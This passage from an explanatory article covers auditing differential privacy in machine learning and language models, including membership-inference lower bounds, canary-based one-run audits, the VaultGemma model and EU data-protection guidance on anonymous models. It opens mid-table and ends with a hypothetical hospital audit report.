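| 8 | over 99.9% |

(The last row uses the same inequality for "non-member" decisions, because the formula above would allow more than 100%.)

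Developers usually get the guarantee from DP-SGD. For each example in a batch, this method computes the gradient, which is the direction and size of the parameter change the example would cause. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise to the sum before updating the model. The length limit keeps any one example from moving the parameters far, and the noise hides most of its effect. A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ based on the amount of noise.

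### How an attack gives a lower bound

An audit works from the other side. Rearranging the inequality gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}} .$$

With an exact counterfactual as reference, Banaei and colleagues identified 3.8% of the documents inserted into OLMo 2 at a 1% false-positive rate. With $\delta$ near zero, that implies an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln 3.8$, or about 1.3. An attack that identified 99% of members at the same rate would imply at least 4.6. If a developer had proved that $\varepsilon$ was at most 2, the second result would reveal a mistake in the proof or the code. (Banaei and colleagues swapped one document for another, so strictly their 1.3 applies to a swap. For adding or removing a single document, the bound could be half as large.)

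These figures treat the measured rates as exact. The 3.8% comes from 4,832 members, and the 1% from about 48 false alarms among as many non-members. If the true-positive rate is at the low end of its likely range and the false-positive rate at the high end, the bound falls to about 0.9. The uncertainty is much larger in a small test. If an attack flags 4 of 100 members and 1 of 100 non-members, the result is compatible with an $\varepsilon$ of zero because the 95% ranges for the two rates overlap so much, even though the measured rates alone give 1.4. An auditor who tries many thresholds and reports the best one also has to correct for that choice.

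### Why a failed attack sets no upper limit

If an attack does no better than guessing, the formula gives $\varepsilon \ge 0$, which is true of every training method. The calculation gives no upper bound on $\varepsilon$, since a better attack might raise the lower bound.

An audit may find far less leakage than a method's known guarantee allows. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) reports a large gap between the proven limit on $\varepsilon$ and the audited value, especially at higher settings. It lists several reasons: the attacker usually sees only the finished model and not the gradients during training, the proven limit may be higher than necessary, and the statistical method can lose precision when $\varepsilon$ is large. According to *UniAud* (2025), audits based on a single training run are much looser when the auditor cannot see inside the model, so they may understate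 the real risk.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports a membership attack with an AUC of 0.965 on Gemma-3-1B after ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with differential privacy, the AUC was 0.489 whether $\varepsilon$ was 3, 5 or 8. These settings give very different guarantees. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker could find at most 20% of members when $\varepsilon$ is 3, but nearly all of them when it is 8. Because the AUC was the same at every setting, the attack's failure cannot be used to infer which guarantee the model has.

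The failure is still informative because the same attack succeeded on the model without differential privacy. That comparison shows that the attack can identify members when a model leaks enough information about them, and that the noise prevented it from doing so here. Without the comparison, a near-chance score could mean that the attack was badly designed.

### Ordinary records and the most exposed ones

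A strong attack can also miss the people most at risk if the auditor averages its results. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with an absurd "defence" that publishes whether one particular person is in the training set and reveals nothing about anyone else. For a dataset of $|D|$ people, every attack on it satisfies

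$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|} .$$

If one person in a dataset of a million has no privacy and everyone else is well protected, even the best attack will score about the same as guessing. Reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate doesn't solve this, because that rate is also an average over everyone. Adding more well-protected people to the dataset lowers the attack's score without helping the person who is exposed.

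Real models have a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure LiRA's success on each image. Over the whole dataset, LiRA identified 4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. At the same false-positive rate, it detected the most vulnerable image in 99.9% of the models trained on it. Before allowing for sampling error, the average implies an $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.7 and the single image at least 6.9. Both bounds are valid, since an inequality that holds for every image also holds for their average, but the average greatly understates the leakage for the most vulnerable image.

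The most vulnerable images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a person labelled "truck" or a boat on land. In a language model's training data, the equivalents are probably texts with rare names or odd wording, which a random sample may miss.

Aerni and colleagues re-examined five methods that claim to protect privacy without a formal guarantee. Earlier tests had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten, partly because they averaged over all images and used attacks that did not suit the defence. One method, HAMP, replaces a classifier's confidence scores with random ones that keep the categories in the same order. This defeats attacks that rely on confidence, but the model's answers stay the same, so an attack that uses only those answers can work. All five methods protected the most vulnerable images less well than DP-SGD did at similar accuracy, even though Aerni and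 colleagues ran DP-SGD with so little noise that its proven limit on $\varepsilon$ was meaningless.

### Canaries and the one-run method

Auditors can rarely train 20,000 models to find the most exposed example, so they plant canaries. These are artificial examples meant to be at least as easy to detect as the most vulnerable real ones.

An audit's result depends heavily on the choice of canaries. With 64 models and 500 mislabelled images as canaries, Aerni and colleagues came close to the result for the single most vulnerable image. Using the 500 most vulnerable real images instead gave a true-positive rate of only 63%, because vulnerability falls off quickly after the first few. Canaries can also make each other harder to detect. If an auditor adds hundreds of pictures of boats on land to the training data, the model learns that boats are sometimes on land, and no single picture stands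 out.

Steinke and colleagues reduced the cost further by showing how to audit a method with one training run:

1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and flips a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it.
2. The developer trains one model on the ordinary data and the included canaries.
3. The auditor scores every canary, for example by its loss.
4. The auditor guesses that the canaries with the most member-like scores were included and those with the least member-like scores were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
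5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and converts the count into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

If $\delta$ is zero, differential privacy lets the auditor guess each coin flip correctly with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

which is 73% when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 88% when it is 2. The guesses all depend on the same model, so they are not independent, and earlier auditors had to assume that this did no harm. Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses is nevertheless no more likely to be high than if each guess were a separate coin flip with that probability.

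Suppose an auditor creates 1,000 canaries, guesses whether each one was in the training data, and is right 600 times. At 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.3. If the auditor guesses only about the 100 canaries with the most extreme scores and gets 90 right, the bound rises to 1.6, provided the number of guesses was chosen before checking the answers. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would prove only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.5, because a less leaky model could produce that result by luck. A small set of canaries therefore limits how high a bound an audit can prove, however much the model leaks.

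Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proven $\varepsilon$ of at most 4. An auditor who could see the parameters throughout training got a lower bound of 1.8, so the true value lies between 1.8 and 4. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

Auditing with one run also limits the choice of attack. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses the plain loss instead of LiRA or RMIA because those attacks need extra models. An auditor who can do dozens of runs, as Aerni and colleagues could, gets a tighter result.

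### Canaries for language models

An auditor of a text model has to decide which kinds of document are very exposed. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses a language model to generate canaries, the documents planted in the training data, at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model choose less likely words more often. On a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, high-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect as members, since surprising text leaves a clearer sign of membership. But moderate-temperature canaries were the easiest to reconstruct, because the model can complete more predictable text more easily. An audit that plants only one kind of canary will therefore probably understate one of the two risks.

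Better canaries can turn an apparently failed audit into a successful one. In a test on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, an attacker identified 4.2% of the canaries in the training data with an earlier design and 49.6% with a newer one, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Before allowing for sampling error, these results imply an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1.4 for the earlier design and 3.9 for the newer one. The newer canaries also gave a lower bound of about 1 for a model with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 4, using an attacker that had no reference models and saw only the finished model.

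Planting canaries requires the developer's cooperation before training. For a finished model, an auditor could instead use random strings already in the training data, such as the hashes that Wei and colleagues tested in BLOOM, and generate new strings in the same format to serve as non-members. This method can test only the random strings that the data happens to contain.

There is still little evidence on how audited leakage changes with model size. *Hubble* provides the closest evidence for models without differential privacy, since its planted texts are in effect canaries with a random number of copies. Except for the most repeated texts, they were easier to detect in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, so an auditor who tested only the smaller model would have underestimated the risk from the larger one.

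### A language model with a guarantee from the start

The limit that differential privacy places on membership inference depends on the amount of noise, the gradient clipping and how many times training uses each example, not on the number of parameters. Model size does change how much the noise affects accuracy, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the beginning. The noise added to each parameter's gradient had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the maximum allowed length of an example's gradient. Across a billion parameters, the total noise was about 19,000 times as long as that maximum, so the summed gradients of a batch of 1,000 examples would always be shorter than the noise. Google used batches of about 518,000 examples, which made the noise about 4%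 as long as the largest possible sum of gradients. With ten times as many parameters and the same noise setting, the privacy guarantee would be unchanged, but the total noise would be about three times as long.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1\times10^{-10}$, so at a 1% false-positive rate, no attack can identify a given training sequence more than about 7.4% of the time. The $\delta$ is less strict than it looks, because developers usually want it to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Here the two are about equal, since 13 trillion tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences.

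The guarantee also covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google counted repeated sequences as separate records. Its sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Applying the definition once per copy gives a limit of $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ copies, so three copies raise the limit from 2 to 6, which would allow an attacker to detect nearly every member. This simple rule is pessimistic, but someone whose details appear on hundreds of web pages has much weaker protection than a limit of 2 would provide.

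Google tested extraction by giving VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages. The model never produced the next 50 tokens, either exactly or with edits of up to 10%, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had reproduced some. A loss attack would have been less informative because VaultGemma was trained on about 13,000 different tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the scaling law predicts that a loss attack will fail on single passages even without added noise.

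The protection makes the model much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, and Google says its overall usefulness is similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma averaged 43% factual accuracy when writing about AI, compared with 52% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model and 28% for the older GPT-2.

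### What data protection authorities ask

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer has fewer duties if a model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set out its test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, is "insignificant" for "any data subject". The assessment must take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

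This is a worst-case standard, so an average attack score cannot show that it has been met. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 randomly chosen people and cannot identify any of them. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of people could still be identifiable, or 3,000 in a training set of a million people. The EDPB also warns that passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

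The EDPB asks authorities to look at the developer's documentation as well as its tests. The documentation may include the ratio of training data to parameters and an analysis of its effect. A high ratio supports the claim that the average training document left little trace in the model. It doesn't show that rare or repeated documents are safe, and the EDPB doesn't treat any single item on the opinion's list as conclusive.

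France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gives more practical advice in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). It lists warning signs that make attack tests necessary, including many parameters relative to the amount of data, duplicates, rare records, fine-tuning on personal data, and training without differential privacy. In one example, a neural network recognises household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes, which would reveal that they were in the training data. The CNIL adds that a test may still be needed when there are no warning signs. It recommends starting with easy attacks, moving on to harder ones, and repeating the analysis as attacks improve.

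In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymous data in general. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 30 October. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat membership inference as one way supposedly anonymous data can reveal something about a person, for example by letting someone work out from a dataset that Alex belongs to a rowing club.

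The draft also describes a test that closely resembles differential privacy. An assessor can check whether a conclusion about John Smith comes from his own data by processing the dataset with and without his records and comparing the results. If the conclusion is equally easy to draw from both, it rests on knowledge about the population rather than his data. Reference models serve the same purpose in membership inference. In differential privacy, $\varepsilon$ limits how much the two results can differ.

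Under the draft, an attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person in a large dataset, provided the attacker is confident enough in the result to treat that person differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone guesses the salary of every employee at a company and gets one right, but cannot tell which one, so the attack is not effective. By this reasoning, an attack with an AUC of 0.55 that reveals a little about everyone may matter less than one with an AUC of 0.501 that identifies one person with certainty.

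An attack that performs near chance gives limited support to a claim of anonymity. It shows that a particular attacker, with particular access, cannot recognise typical records, but it cannot show that the risk is insignificant for everyone. The evidence is stronger if the same attack finds planted canaries or succeeds on a less protected version of the model, because the auditor then knows that the attack works.

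A successful attack doesn't automatically settle the legal question either. Under the draft, failing one of the tests leads to further analysis, and the conclusion must be able to affect the person's rights or interests. Learning that a public web page was in a web-scale dataset may affect nobody, unlike learning that someone's notes were in a cancer clinic's dataset.

### What a sound audit report would state

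A reader can interpret a weak result only if the auditor explains how the test worked. The table shows what an auditor could report about a hypothetical one-billion-parameter model that a hospital fine-tuned on patients' notes.

| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Exposures | Three epochs; near-duplicates removed, but up to four notes per patient remain |
| Tokens per parameter | 0.02 in fine-tuning (20 million tokens) |
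| Attacker's access | Loss on any text, but not the parameters |
| Reference models | The public model before fine-tuning, and 16 models fine-tuned on random halves of similar notes |
| Members and non-members | Split at random before training; a classifier without access to the model has an AUC of 0.50 |
| Ordinary notes | 1.2% TPR at 1% FPR, with 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members |
| Worst-case canaries | 1,000 notes with rare names and drugs, each included by coin flip; 90 of 100 guesses correct, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.6 at 95% confidence |
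| Extraction | None of 1,000 member notes completed from their first 50 tokens |

If the hospital published only the result for ordinary notes, the model would look safe. The canaries show that an attacker can recognise some unusual notes with good accuracy, which is unsurprising given the low number of tokens per parameter. The extraction test suggests that the attacker would already need a copy of a note to learn anything from the model, but it used 1,000 typical notes, too few to rule out that the model can reproduce a rare one. The hospital could reasonably say that this attack seldom recognises a typical note, but not that the model is anonymous. A patient with a rare disease would have good reason to ask for differential privacy or for the removal of their notes before training.
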